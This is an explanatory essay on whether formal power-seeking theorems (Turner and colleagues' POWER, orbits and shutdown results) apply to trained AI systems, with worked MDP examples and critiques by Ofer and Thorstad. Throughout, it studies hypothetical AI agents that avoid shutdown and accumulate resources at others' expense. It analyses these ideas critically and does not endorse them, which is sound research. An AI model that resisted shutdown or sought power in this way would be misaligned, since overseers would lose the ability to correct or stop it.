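# Do formal power-seeking theorems apply to trained AI systems?

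## Markov decision processes, rewards and training by gradient descent

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about which actions stay useful when the goal changes. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best known of them in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*: in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions (rules that give a number to each state of the world) make it optimal to keep options open and, where shutdown is possible, to avoid it. But optimal behaviour is a mathematical ideal, and today's AI systems are neural networks that developers trained through a very large number of small adjustments. Turner and colleagues wrote that they expected future work to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

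### The instrumental convergence thesis and its critics

Before the proof, Omohundro (2007) had argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources, unless someone explicitly counteracted these tendencies. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gave a short version of the self-protection argument, roughly that a machine whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stay on because it can't play when it is off.

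Bostrom (2012) gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. Certain things, once attained, make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is in most cases and in many different circumstances. Bostrom infers from their usefulness that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, and the thesis includes this prediction. His first example is survival. An agent that places no value on its own existence may still have a reason to survive, because it can then work towards a future goal.

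Critics saw this as projecting human nature onto machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured animals that had them. AI systems have no such history, so nothing would have given them these instincts. On this view, intelligence helps a system achieve its goals but does not determine what they are.

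A proof could answer part of that. If staying on helps with most goals in a precisely described environment, that is a fact about the environment, and it can be derived without assuming anything about instincts. Turner and colleagues presented their work in these terms, as a way to clarify the debate. Turner also described a more technical motive in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He had earlier built agents that were penalized for changing their own ability to achieve randomly generated goals. These agents avoided side effects that nobody had told them to avoid, and he wanted to know what in the structure of the world made that happen. He informally guessed that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, since an agent that dies can't achieve any of them.

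A proof of this kind does not address the other half of LeCun and Zador's argument, that people decide which goals a machine serves. The dispute over anthropomorphism also continues. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), a reporter asked Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, whether Anthropic's model Claude has a survival instinct. In reply, Hinton appealed to what any sufficiently intelligent agent would realise once it could create subgoals.

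### A decision problem with four states

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, or MDPs, the standard model of a decision problem in reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot operates in a small building, and at every time step the world is in one of four states: the robot is in the Hall, the Workshop or the Store, or it is Off. The actions available to the robot depend on the state. From the Hall it can press its own off switch or go to the Workshop. From the Workshop it can stay or go to the Store, and from the Store it can stay or go back to the Workshop. The robot cannot leave Off, so Off is a terminal state, the theorem's usual model of shutdown.

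A transition rule gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. In this building, all the probabilities are 0 or 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. An MDP also assumes that the agent can observe which state it is in. If its observations are partial or noisy, the problem is a *partially observable* MDP.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. With two choices in each of three rooms, the robot has eight policies that leave nothing to chance. To rank them one needs a reward function and a discount rate. The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of a reward with each further step into the future. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected total of the discounted rewards:

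V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the present state, s₁ the next one, and so on. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats by this measure. Here is one possible reward function, with the best achievable value from each state when γ is 0.9.

| State | Reward | Best action | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | go to Workshop | 8.28 |
| Workshop | 0.2 | go to Store | 9.2 |
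| Store | 1 | stay | 10 |
| Off | 0.5 | (none matters) | 5 |

The figures are calculated by working backwards. A robot that stays in the Store collects 1 at every step, and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. From the Workshop it collects 0.2 and then moves to a state worth 10, discounted once, so the Workshop is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. From the Hall, going to the Workshop is worth 0.9 × 9.2 = 8.28 and pressing the switch is worth only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the optimal policy is to go to the Workshop. The same method works when moves have random outcomes. If the door to the Workshop stuck one time in five and left the robot in the Hall, the value of the Hall would fall to about 8.08.

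This result depends on both the discount rate and the rewards. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets γ as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, so an agent with γ = 0.9 plans for about ten steps. Below γ = 0.375, the robot's optimal policy is to press the switch, because Off gives its mediocre reward immediately, while the Store's higher reward comes too late to make up for the Workshop's low one. If γ stays at 0.9 but the rewards for Off and the Store are swapped, so that Off gives 1 and the Store gives 0.5, pressing the switch is worth 9 and going to the Workshop is worth 4.23.

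That last case is possible only because Off carries its own reward. In Murphy's textbook convention, a terminal state yields no further reward, whereas Turner and colleagues let a reward function assign any number to any state, including shutdown. The reward functions they count therefore include those that give Off the highest reward of any state.

The definition of an optimal policy does not include a method for finding one. A person can find one by hand for a problem with four states. For larger problems, dynamic programming can find one exactly if the states and actions still fit in a table and the transitions and rewards are known. Usually the transitions and rewards are not known, so engineers use methods that learn a good policy from experience.

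### Training by small changes of weight

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Used as a policy, it takes a description of the state and outputs a probability for each action. Training starts from random weights, so the network's first behaviour is more or less arbitrary. The network acts, the training program scores the result, and an algorithm changes every weight slightly to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats a huge number of times. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the score would change if that weight increased slightly. Strictly, "gradient descent" means using the gradient to adjust the weights so that an error decreases, but the same procedure with the sign reversed increases a reward.

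To illustrate one step of training with the robot, suppose that a single weight controls the choice in the Hall, that the two actions start at 50% each, and that the robot already heads for the Store and stays there whenever it reaches the Workshop. The return is then 8.28 for going to the Workshop and 4.5 for pressing the switch, an average of 6.39. In policy-gradient methods, the simplest family of algorithms, the size of the weight change depends on how far the return is above or below such an average. If the robot goes to the Workshop, the return is 1.89 above average, and a typical small step size (0.1) raises the probability of going there from 50% to about 52.4%. Pressing the switch instead gives a return 1.89 below average, which makes pressing less likely and raises the probability of going to the Workshop by the same amount. After a few hundred such steps, the robot would leave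 the switch alone nearly every time.

In real training, a network has no separate weight for each situation, so an update prompted by events in the Hall also shifts behaviour in the Store and in places the network has never encountered. The reward sets the size and direction of the weight changes, but the network may or may not end up aiming at that reward. The trained policy is how the network behaves once training stops, whether or not that behaviour is optimal for anything.

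### How developers train a current language model

Language models such as Claude or GPT go through several kinds of training, and only some of them involve a reward. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the parameters (another word for weights) start at random values and the first stage is pre-training on large bodies of text. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as the expected value of

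Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the log-probability that the model assigns to each actual next token xₜ, added up over the text. Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses nearly the same formula. The text now consists of prompts with good responses, and the sum runs over the response only. In both stages the model has an example to match, and nobody scores the consequences of anything it does.

Later stages of training use reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two main forms. One relies on human feedback and suits qualities such as politeness or harmlessness, for which no single response is correct. In the usual version, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a second model to predict their preferences, and that model's score serves as the reward. The other form rewards answers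 that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or code that has to pass tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, likens reinforcement learning to a sculptor because it reshapes attempts that the model already makes. It adds that developers who train on checkable tasks often skip the preference stage.

Companies publish little about how they train their best models. Anthropic writes that Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, was pre-trained on large, diverse datasets and then went through "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant with the intended values. Open projects provide more detail. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents six models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi. The largest, with about 379 billion parameters, learned to predict 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Other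 models had generated a large part of this material, so "human text" is not quite the right name for it. The team continued training with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, including records of AI agents at work.

Next the team trained five copies by reinforcement learning, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included knowing when to abstain). Each copy acted in an environment such as a software sandbox, a search engine or a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcome, and the update made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the weights of the five copies into one model and finished with fine-tuning on demonstrations. Training therefore does not always follow the textbook order, and the finished network is the product of several objectives rather than a single reward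 function.

### From "optimal for most reward functions" to "likely in a trained system"

An argument that starts from the theorem and ends with a prediction about a trained network needs all of the following assumptions.

- The network's surroundings resemble the theorem's environments: a finite set of states, an agent that can observe which one it is in, and symmetries that make the futures open to a surviving agent include a relabelled copy of the futures that shutdown leaves.
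- The network gives the distant future nearly as much weight as the present, as the broadest of the results about shutdown require.
- Training produces a system that acts to bring about outcomes of some kind, and a reward function can describe those outcomes, whether or not it matches the reward used in training.
- The trained policy comes close enough to an optimal one to share its tendency to keep options open.
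- Training can find the behaviour in question, which means that the network tries it, or something like it, and that the updates then strengthen it.
- A majority in the theorem's count of reward functions, where every relabelling of the same rewards counts equally, says something about which goals developers and training are likely to produce.
- For a language model, there is a sensible answer to what the states, the actions and the terminal state are.

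## What the theorem on optimal policies proves

Turner and colleagues published the final version of their theorem at NeurIPS in 2021. They start from an MDP without a reward function and ask which actions would be optimal for many different reward functions. Because there are infinitely many reward functions, they compare the sets of futures that different actions make available rather than solving the problem separately for each function.

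### State visit distributions

To describe a future, Turner and colleagues count how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. If e(s) is a list with a 1 in the place for state s and a 0 everywhere else, then a policy that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on has the *state visit distribution*

f = e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …

When moves have random outcomes, f is the expected value of this sum.

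Suppose the robot in the four-state building, again with γ = 0.9, starts in the Hall, goes through the Workshop to the Store and stays there. Its discounted visit counts are 1 for the Hall, 0.9 for the Workshop and 8.1 for the Store. Multiplying each count by the reward for that state (0, 0.2 and 1) and adding the results gives 8.28, the same value as before. The counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, so policies differ only in how they divide this total among the states.

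Visit distributions therefore separate the environment from the goal. The robot has eight policies but only four visit distributions from the Hall, because it can only end up Off, stay in the Workshop, stay in the Store, or alternate between the two rooms forever. From Off, it has only one. Alternating is never the single best choice, whatever the rewards, because staying in the better room is always at least as good. The proofs can often ignore such "dominated" distributions.

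### POWER and its two corrections

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent's optimal value, V*(s, γ), is how well it could do from state s with reward function R. A natural first measure of power is the average of this value over many reward functions. In the paper's main numerical example, each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

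This average has two defects. It grows without limit as the agent becomes more far-sighted: for Off it is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, and for the Store it is 6.5 and 66.5. It also includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer influence. The final definition corrects both:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the present state's reward. The remaining sum begins with γR(s₁), so dividing by γ gives the next step's reward full weight. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the discounted sum into a weighted average, which puts POWER on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

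For uniform rewards, the POWER of the shutdown state is 1/2, because the robot has only one future there and one random draw averages 1/2. A state with two lasting options, such as the Store, has a POWER of 2/3, because the robot can stay there or move to the Workshop and stay there, and the larger of two random draws averages 2/3. Neither figure depends on the discount rate.

The paper also gives an intermediate case with two states, where the agent can stay in the first but has to leave the second immediately. The POWER of the first state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. If the second state has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only on every other step.

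POWER-seeking is defined only as a comparison between two actions. One action "seeks more POWER" than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Turner and colleagues also prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. For a far-sighted agent, then, a step it can immediately undo makes almost no difference to POWER. Large differences come from steps that are hard to undo, and shutdown is the extreme case.

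An earlier measure of power is information-theoretic empowerment. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a chosen number of steps. Turner and colleagues compare two small environments in which this number is the same at every horizon. In one, the agent can choose an early outcome and a later outcome independently, while in the other, the early choice restricts the later one. POWER is higher where the choices are independent, for most reward functions. POWER assumes an agent that can find the best policy for any goal, but an appendix adapts the definition to agents that can't.

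POWER also depends on which reward functions are averaged, which is a more serious difficulty. If the only reward function gives 1 to Off and 0 to every other state, then Off has the highest POWER of any state in the building. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a comparison that does not depend on one choice of reward functions to say that shutdown offers little power "in general".

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

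The theorem uses a reward function's orbit, which is the set of all reward functions you can get by reassigning its values among the states.

Suppose an agent can choose between shutdown and three other end states, and cares only about which one it ends up in. There are 24 ways to assign the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the four states, one to each.

| Value of shutdown | Arrangements | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
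| 3 | 6 | shutdown |
| 2 | 6 | the end state worth 3 |
| 1 | 6 | the end state worth 3 |
| 0 | 6 | the end state worth 3 |

Shutdown is optimal in 6 of the 24 arrangements, and avoiding it is optimal in the other 18. Any four different values would give the same count.

Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote among the members of the orbit. One option beats another "for most reward functions" if, in every orbit, the first is strictly better under at least as many members as the second is. Ties do not count. If the values are 3, 3, 1 and 0, for example, the orbit has only 12 members. Shutdown ties with another end state for the highest value in six of them, and avoiding shutdown is strictly better in the other six. If all four values are equal, the orbit has a single member and the vote is 0 to 0, which also satisfies the definition.

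So "most" guarantees only that the cases in favor are at least as numerous as the cases against. The three-to-one margin in the table is larger than the 2021 theorem guarantees. Turner and colleagues asked in their discussion whether an environment with more symmetries would guarantee a larger majority. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved that it does under suitable conditions.

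The definition treats every member of an orbit equally, although some may be more likely than others in practice, as noted in a footnote to the 2021 paper. Its results also cannot always be combined. If most reward functions rank a large room above a small one, and most rank the small room above shutdown, it does not follow that most produce the whole ranking, because the two majorities may consist of different reward functions.

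The same comparison across permutations works for an agent whose reward function is uncertain, except that one permutes the probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single function. If the rewards are independent and uniform, permuting the states leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit has only one member. A claim about "most" of the orbit is then an ordinary statement about probability or average value under that distribution.

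### Why the larger set cannot lose the vote

The proof swaps the values of shutdown and end state A in each of the six arrangements where shutdown has the value 3. A then has the 3, so avoiding shutdown is optimal. A second swap would restore the original arrangement, so two different arrangements never become the same one. The six arrangements that make shutdown optimal therefore correspond to six different ones that make it suboptimal, and shutdown cannot be optimal in a majority of arrangements.

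For the general proof, futures take the place of end states. Suppose one action leads to a small set of futures, and another leads to a larger set that contains a copy of the small one. "Copy" means that some exchange of states, in pairs, turns every future in the small set into a future in the large set. Suppose also that for some reward function the best future in the small set is strictly better than anything in the large set. Now swap the rewards according to the same pairs:

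best of large set after ≥ best of small set before > best of large set before ≥ best of small set after

The first step holds because the small set's best future has a counterpart in the large set, which now earns what that future earned before. The middle step is the assumption that the small set was ahead under the original reward function. The last step holds because each future in the small set now earns what its counterpart in the large set earned before, which cannot exceed the large set's old maximum. So every reward function that puts the small set ahead is paired with one in the same orbit that puts the large set ahead.

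The argument needs the copy to be exact, and it needs an agent that picks the best available future.

### Keeping options open at any discount rate

Proposition 6.9 in the paper applies the argument to a choice between two actions. Suppose the futures that follow action a contain a copy of the futures that follow action b. Then, for most reward functions,

- a leads to at least as much POWER as b, provided that b cannot lead back to the present state;
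- a is at least as likely as b to be optimal, provided that the agent has no third way into the states that lie beyond a and b.

Both parts hold for every discount rate. If *a* offers something extra that is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse statements are false for any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

The robot in the Hall meets these conditions. If it presses the switch, it has only one possible future, in which it is Off from the next step onwards. If it goes to the Workshop, it can stay there from the next step onwards, and this future is identical to the first with Off and the Workshop swapped. The Store is an extra option. Leaving the switch alone is therefore optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate. The reward function in the robot's table makes pressing optimal when γ is below 0.375, so it is in the minority at those discount rates.

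A small change to the building spoils this. Put a Corridor between the Hall and the Workshop, in which the robot cannot stop. Being Off from the next step onwards no longer has an exact copy, because the robot needs two steps to reach a room where it can stay. Consider the orbit in which one state has a reward of −1 and the other four have 0:

| State with −1 | Optimal in the Hall, for γ between 0 and 1 |
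|---|---|
| Off | go to the Corridor |
| Corridor | press the switch |
| Workshop | press the switch |
| Hall | tie |
| Store | tie |

Shutdown is optimal twice as often as avoiding it, because the robot can avoid it only by walking through the Corridor and the Workshop. If either of them is the bad state, being Off is better. This holds at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.999.

Turner and colleagues' main illustration has the same feature. Their agent can shut down immediately or go into one of two rooms, each with an entrance where the agent cannot stay. Proposition 6.9 applies to the choice between the rooms, but not to the choice between a room and shutdown, for which Turner and colleagues needed a different result. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosophical critique of the theorem, goes further than the proposition allows by applying it to both choices at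 every discount rate.

### Avoiding shutdown when only the long run counts

Theorem 6.13 concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. A single step, such as walking through a corridor once, has no effect on that average. Only the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run matters. Turner and colleagues call this a *recurrent state distribution*, and it is the limit of (1 − γ)f as γ approaches 1. The robot's building has four such distributions: always Off, always in the Workshop, always in the Store, and half the time in each room.

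The theorem compares two sets of these long-run outcomes. If one set contains a copy of the other, and neither set shares a state with the remaining undominated outcomes, then most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set. The agent no longer has to arrive at the same time in both cases, so such copies are much easier to find.

Corollary 6.14 applies to any given state in which an agent could stay for ever. If there is at least one other such state, agents that maximize average reward tend to end up somewhere other than the given state. If there are at least three such states in total, the reverse claim, that these agents tend to end up in the given state, is false.

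The corollary applies to the Store as much as to Off. For most reward functions, an optimal robot does not have to stay in the Store forever. The robot can enter the Store and then leave, but it can't leave Off. An agent that is going to end up elsewhere must therefore never enter a terminal state such as Off. This is how Turner and colleagues get from "tends not to stay in any one state" to "tends to avoid shutdown".

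"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies its theorem to the video game Pac-Man, in which the player dies on meeting a ghost. The example keeps the game's rules of movement but drops the usual score. Going left leads to immediate death and a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. For most reward functions, it is therefore optimal not to go left if the goal is to maximize average reward over time, even though hardly any of these functions resemble the real score.

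A result that holds for the infinite average can fail at every discount rate below 1, however close, when outcomes tie. If a reward function has a single best long-run outcome, the agent heads for that outcome once the discount rate γ is high enough. But in the building with the Corridor, an average-reward robot is indifferent when the −1 is in the Corridor or the Workshop, because it passes through that room only once. In the one remaining case, it strictly prefers to avoid shutdown. At any discount rate below 1, the robot prefers shutdown in both of the tied cases, so shutdown is again preferred in two cases out of three.

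Turner and colleagues show that an action that strictly seeks more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount rates sufficiently close to 1, because POWER changes continuously with γ. They left to future work how the probability that an action is optimal at γ = 1 relates to that probability at nearby discount rates.

### A known reward function and its orbit

Turner and colleagues write that their results apply to individual reward functions as well as to distributions over them. This is true but easy to misread. Every reward function has an orbit, and the theorem describes what is optimal for most functions in that orbit. It does not determine whether a known reward function belongs to that majority.

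Thorstad gives an example in the paper's own environment. The reward is 3 for shutdown and at most 2 for every other state, so an agent with this reward function shuts itself down. If the 3 is swapped with the reward of a state in the left-hand or right-hand room, the agent goes toward that room instead. Most of the permuted reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, as the theorem requires, but the agent with the original function still shuts down.

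If we know the reward function, we can find out what is optimal only by solving the decision problem for that function, as in the robot's table. The theorem is informative only if we don't know which reward function in the orbit the agent has, or if we want to know how many of the others would have led to a different choice.

### More POWER can be a detour

An optimal agent doesn't always move towards states with more POWER, although the other common misreading of the theorem is that it does. Appendix B of the paper contains a counterexample with uniform rewards and γ = 1. From the starting state, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is more likely to be optimal, with a probability of 2/3 compared with 1/3 for the first.

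Turner had drawn the stronger conclusion from an earlier version of the theorem, until Rohin Shah (a co-author of the 2021 paper) and the researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out the problem. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, the correction Turner posted in late 2019, uses an example that Shah suggested. A student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. Trade school keeps all three careers available, because the student can still go to college afterward, while college keeps only two. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, two times out of three the student wants a career that requires college and goes there directly.

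The numbers in Appendix B have the same explanation. The best of three uniform draws averages 3/4, and the best of two averages 2/3. The third option raises POWER because it is sometimes the best, and it can do so even if it is useless for most goals. Turner and colleagues show that the problem does not depend on uniform rewards, because an action can seek more POWER for most reward distributions without being optimal for most.

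The problem is that the two sets of outcomes overlap. The student can reach the college careers by either route, so trade school is a detour for anyone who wants one of them. When two actions lead to sets of long-run outcomes that do not overlap, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger set tends both to have more POWER and to be optimal for average-reward agents. A choice between shutdown and continued operation usually meets these conditions, because an agent in a terminal state cannot reach any other state. A choice between gathering more resources first and pursuing the goal directly may well not meet them.

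### Limits that the 2021 paper states

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable MDPs. Turner and colleagues pointed out that most real-world tasks are only partially observable, and that in complex environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They still expected their main conclusions to generalise, partly because reinforcement learning researchers try to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones. Irregular randomness in an environment can also destroy the exact copies that Theorem 6.13 requires.

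An MDP also has only one decision-maker, so the behaviour of any other people in the building has to be part of the transition rule. POWER measures what the agent could achieve and does not account for what anyone else loses. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

In its discussion section, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" goes beyond its proofs and suggests that a hypothetical real-world agent maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating it if it physically could. It also conjectures that, for γ close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that the paper offers little argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources, and the detour example shows why that step needs one. The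 paper presents the claim about resources as an extrapolation, and its conclusion cautions that the results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

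## When real environments have the required symmetries

The theorem applies only if the larger branch of a choice contains an exact copy of the smaller one and the two do not overlap. Having many more options on one side is not enough.

Turner and colleagues call the symmetries required by their results for every discount rate "hard-to-satisfy", and a single Corridor was enough to break one. They expect their average-reward results to apply much more widely, because the environments that researchers build tend to be regular. For example, suppose a robot can move around three similar rooms, and its position consists of a room number and a place within the room. Changing the room number turns any long-run outcome in one room into a corresponding outcome in another. Turner accepted that a randomly generated environment would probably not have such copies.

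The most persistent critic on this point was a forum commenter called Ofer, who argued with Turner in several long threads while the paper was being revised. Ofer complained that readers needed about twenty definitions to find out which environments the theorems cover, and that informal summaries made the coverage sound wider than it is. Ofer did not dispute that the theorems prove something.

### Random moves

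The theorems allow random transitions, but a copy's probabilities must then match too. Ofer gave the example of an action that kills the agent with probability 0.7515746. If nothing on the other branch has that probability, no relabelling of states will produce a match. According to Ofer, the theorem covers Pac-Man only because the ghosts move predictably whenever they can kill the player. If one ghost moved at random, a surviving player could never be certain of reaching a particular final screen, whereas a player who dies now is certain to reach one.

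Some randomness is harmless. If the door to the Workshop sticks one time in five, the robot still gets through eventually, and its long-run outcomes don't change.

The theorem's conclusion can fail when the randomness never stops. Suppose that each time the robot tries to stay in the Workshop or the Store, or to move between them, there is a 1% chance that it ends up in the wrong room. It can then spend at most 99% of its time in the room it prefers, whereas a robot that is Off stays Off. Now take the orbit in which one state has a reward of −1 and the others have 0, for a robot that maximises average reward. If the −1 is on Off, the robot should stay on. If it is on either room, the robot can't avoid that room entirely, so its best average while on is −0.01 and it should press the switch. If it is on the Hall, the robot is indifferent. Two of the four reward functions therefore favour shutdown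 and only one favours staying on, however small the chance of a slip. In this building, it is false that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, in the theorem's sense of "most".

Turner replied that the theorems should almost hold in an environment that almost has the symmetries, and he sketched an argument for rewards drawn independently and uniformly. The example supports him for such rewards, since the 1% slip raises the probability that shutdown is optimal only from 33.3% to 33.7%. The theorems fail here only for orbits in which the two highest rewards are equal or nearly equal.

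Ofer's objection therefore applies to the final version of the paper, but it weakens the guarantee for every orbit much more than it weakens the general tendency. Turner and colleagues briefly mention the problem as a topic for future work on "almost similar" sets of outcomes. The problem is likely to arise in practice, because a machine that is off stays off, while almost everything a running machine does has an uncertain outcome.

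### Loops and steps that the agent can undo

Ofer also argued that the theorems may not apply where the agent can loop, and do not apply where it can undo a step. For shutdown, these objections mostly do not apply to the final version. Its corollary about average reward needs only one state other than shutdown where the agent could stay forever, even if there are also loops. The robot may also be able to walk back from the Workshop to the Hall, but this does not matter because it still cannot undo pressing the switch.

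The objection about loops succeeds if the agent has nowhere else to stay. For example, a patrol robot might only be able to switch itself off or alternate between two rooms forever. If one of the three states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, patrolling is better in two cases out of three. If one has a reward of −1 and the others have 0, shutdown is better in two cases out of three, so neither option is favored in every orbit.

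When the loop is on the smaller branch, the larger branch has no exact copy of it, but the theorem's conclusion can still hold. Suppose one action commits the robot to touring three rooms forever, while another lets it settle in any one of a thousand. No single room is a copy of the tour, but settling in the best of three rooms is always at least as good as touring all three, so the argument from swapping rewards still works. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for its conclusion.

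Claims about what the agent will do next are harder to support when it can undo or delay a step. Ofer's example was a car on a one-way street. Suppose the car can stop at any of five places but can't reverse, and the last place represents shutdown. If the rewards are independent and only the long run counts, each place is best with probability 1/5. The first place has the most POWER because every other place is still ahead, yet the car drives on from it four times out of five. Turner answered that the branches are not separate here, since a car that waits can still drive on later. He added that the result about final outcomes holds for the street, because the car ends up somewhere other than the last place four times out of five.

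The final version therefore limits its claim about actions to "a fork in the road", where the two sets of outcomes do not overlap. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

### The vase

The disagreement was sharpest over a robot in a room with a vase. An earlier version of the paper suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase, because breaking it removes options. Ofer replied that a reward function that ignores the vase gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking it. Among reward functions that do depend on the vase, swapping "intact" and "broken" in the description of every state turns each one that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase. Turner answered that he had meant only the next step, and the final version says that optimal policies tend to avoid *immediately* breaking the vase.

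A small example shows that both of them were partly right. A robot in a doorway has to step forward to a near spot, and it can knock the vase over as it does so. On each later step, it can stand at the near spot or a far one, and it can knock over the vase if it is still whole. Rewards are independent, and the discount rate is very close to 1.

The robot could stay in any of four states, and each is equally likely to be the best. The vase is broken in two of them, so an optimal robot eventually breaks it half the time. But it breaks the vase on its first step only 3/8 of the time. It does so whenever the best state is the near spot with a broken vase, which has a probability of 1/4. If the best state is the far spot with a broken vase, the robot passes the near spot once on the way and breaks the vase first only if that makes the near spot more rewarding, which adds 1/8. The robot therefore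 tends to delay breaking the vase but has no lasting tendency to spare it.

Even this depends on treating the broken vase as a single state. If the state description records each shard's position, and the robot can push the shards around, breaking the vase may open up more options than it removes, because the shards can be arranged in many ways.

### Counting the states

The same problem affects shutdown. If the rewards in the earlier choice between shutdown and three other end states are independent and all have the same continuous distribution, shutdown is optimal with probability 1/4, the same share as in the count of arrangements. Turner and Tadepalli prove that in the two-room environment from the 2021 paper, avoiding the one shutdown state is likewise optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit.

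Now suppose that the machine writes a message to a log as it switches off. The agent can choose among five messages, and the model treats each one as a separate end state. Five of the eight end states are then forms of shutdown, so the probability that shutdown is optimal is 5/8, even though nothing else about the machine or its surroundings has changed.

| How the model represents shutdown | Probability that shutdown is optimal |
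|---|---|
| One end state | 25% |
| Five end states, and the agent chooses the message | 62.5% |
| Five end states, and chance chooses the message | 15% |
| 97 end states, and the agent chooses the message | 97% |

If chance picks the message and rewards are uniform, shutdown is worth the average of five random draws, which beats the best of the other three only 15% of the time. So extra states favour a branch only if the agent can choose among them. Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. That figure also depends on how many "game over" states there are.

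Ofer raised this difficulty with a different example, a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, two different routes never lead to the same state. The states then form a tree that branches at the same rate everywhere, and if rewards are independent, every state has equal POWER.

Turner wrote that he had once agreed that the theorems depend on subjective modelling choices, but had changed his mind. He gave his reasons in *MDPs are not subjective*, an essay that quotes Ofer and was first posted on a forum as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. A policy network takes in observations and outputs actions, each encoded in a particular form. The observations might be camera images or game screens, and the actions might be numbers sent to a motor. If the next observation depends only on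 the present observation and action, these two encodings and the workings of the world together determine the MDP. The claim that the red ghost hides "5 googolplex" different end states is therefore a factual claim about the encoding, and it is false for Pac-Man. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die at once.

He dealt with the blog similarly. The example works only if the agent's choices still affect the record after the agent has been destroyed. An ordinary security camera does not meet this condition, because a robot that is off no longer affects what the camera records.

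This reply makes the MDP depend on the agent's architecture as well as on the world. Another commenter pointed out that somebody still has to choose the architecture, and that a crude enough encoding could reduce everything Pac-Man does after surviving to a single state. Turner agreed that no encoding is uniquely correct. He proposed working out the theory's predictions for each encoding engineers might use. He thought it plausible, but did not claim, that the choice would seldom matter much.

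I find no fault with this as an answer to the charge of subjectivity.

The number of states may not affect what an agent would want. An engineer could create five end states just by adding a choice of log messages to the final screen, and their number would then reflect how the environment was encoded.

### Dreamland

Thorstad turns this into a philosophical objection. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave. Within Dreamland, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, and the agent can stay in a Dreamland state as it can in the rooms, then Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By the theorem's standard, most reward functions then favour Dreamland over each room, at every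 discount rate.

One possible response is to accept the result that most agents would enter Dreamland. Thorstad argues that the danger would then be easy to remove, because developers could tell their agents about Dreamland and persuade those that won't shut down to go there instead.

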